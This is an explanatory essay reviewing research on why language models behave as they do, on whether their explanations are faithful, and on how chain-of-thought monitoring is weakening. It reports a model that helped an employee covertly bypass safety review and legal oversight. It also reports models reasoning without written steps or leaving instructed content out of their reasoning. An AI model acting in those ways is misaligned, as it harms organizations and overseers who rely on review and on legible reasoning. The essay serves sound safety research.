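Most messages to a chatbot don't contain a neat set of facts, as exam questions and patient records do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behavior in models' replies to real prompts from people. Their system takes tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations, and collects 30 replies to each. A language model flags unexpected behavior, and an AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.

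For example, in 26 of 30 replies, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of values that a function called randomNum could return. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 replies. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Another investigation examined why a model had helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The agent traced this permission to one of the model's instructions, which was to be "direct, honest, and bold". An auditor who read only the employee's request could not have found this reason.

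Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, and don't assume that the agent's explanations are correct. An edit counts as changing the behavior if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves the rate by at most 15. This is a version of the reversal test for contrastive explanations. It can show that the parameter names made a difference, but not that they would produce the mistake in other code.

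They used these results to test three tools that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Activation oracles answer questions about the activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labeled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behavior. It did no better when it could query one of the tools than when it had only the conversation. The same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

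The tools usually detected both the behavior and the concept that the edit targeted, but almost never linked the two. When an edit changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included the causal relationship in only 0.6% of cases. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find the cause inside the model when its explanation and chain of thought both omit it. The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier studies, where researchers trained an artificial quirk into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, while the cause of natural behavior is an ordinary part of the prompt.

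Training the models to predict their own behavior worked better. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned to say whether a given edit would change what they had just done. Both improved substantially on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source, and did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also got better at recognizing when a planted hint had changed their answer, although the training had not targeted hints.

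Training models to volunteer explanations was less successful. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to a planted cue rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On natural behavior, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their specific, confident claims about edits were often wrong. A model that explains a refusal has to volunteer the reason, so the good results on yes/no questions may not carry over to refusals.

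The study also found no sign that models have special knowledge of themselves, contrary to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. After Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about their own behavior and on data about the other's, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because this study tested small models after special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested explanations from a wide range of models without that training, and a model's own explanations had only a small advantage over another model's.

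That suggests an auditor could investigate a refusal by having an outside agent edit the request and see what changes the decision, instead of asking the model why it refused. Karvonen and colleagues say that the system can search for other kinds of behavior. A full investigation costs about one to two dollars with Claude Opus, which is affordable for a sample of refusals but not for every one. The auditor would still need to test whether the facts that made a difference were together sufficient for the refusal.

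### Testing the tests

Most measures of faithfulness have never been tested on explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such test cases by changing what models believe. Suppose we make one copy of a model believe that Berlin is the capital of France and another believe that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation that Berlin is the capital is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and a measure that scored at random would do so half the time.

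Of seven measures of faithfulness tested on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, none beat chance on all four tasks with both models, and none reliably beat chance on questions that required several steps of reasoning. Paraphrasing the chain of thought, the most dependable method, was significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. On the simple factual task, replacing the chain of thought with dots picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model but 28% for the other. In a smaller test with models of up to 72 billion parameters, size made no consistent difference.

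Some of the worst results come from how ties are counted. Two of the measures, including one that tests whether an explanation helps to predict the output, grade each explanation pass or fail, so both explanations in a pair usually get the same score. Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure, so these measures scored close to 0% instead of 50%. Measures that track changes in the model's probabilities did much better than pass/fail versions of the same tests. We can therefore infer little from the low prediction score about *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which averages accuracy over thousands of altered cases.

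The ground truth is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers mostly tried to change a model's beliefs by putting a false statement in its prompt, then checked whether this had worked by seeing which explanation the model found more likely. On the factual task, it nearly always favored the intended explanation, but on a task about analogies it did so less than half the time. The model may have ignored the false statement on the analogy task, in which case the supposedly faithful explanation was not faithful.

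Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in tests that alter the chain of thought. If cutting the reasoning short changes the answer, the answer depended on that text, but the text may still give the wrong reason. The sufficient-reasons definition of faithfulness would handle the France example correctly, as long as the evaluator's list of factors includes the false statement in the prompt. For the copy whose prompt says Berlin, an explanation that cites London fails the truth test because nothing in that prompt says London. If the false belief were in the model's weights instead, it would not be a fact about the request, and the evaluator would need another way to vary it.

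### Reasoning that is never written down

Models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and did so without written steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

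The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, though they struggled to keep doing this over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit content without being told to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

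A model that can solve a hard problem without writing anything down can presumably decide whether to refuse a request in the same way. Its chain of thought might then only justify a decision it had already made. Mayne, Kang and colleagues expect this to become more common. They argue that an explanation should count as faithful if it correctly describes the model's reasoning, whether or not writing it influenced the answer.
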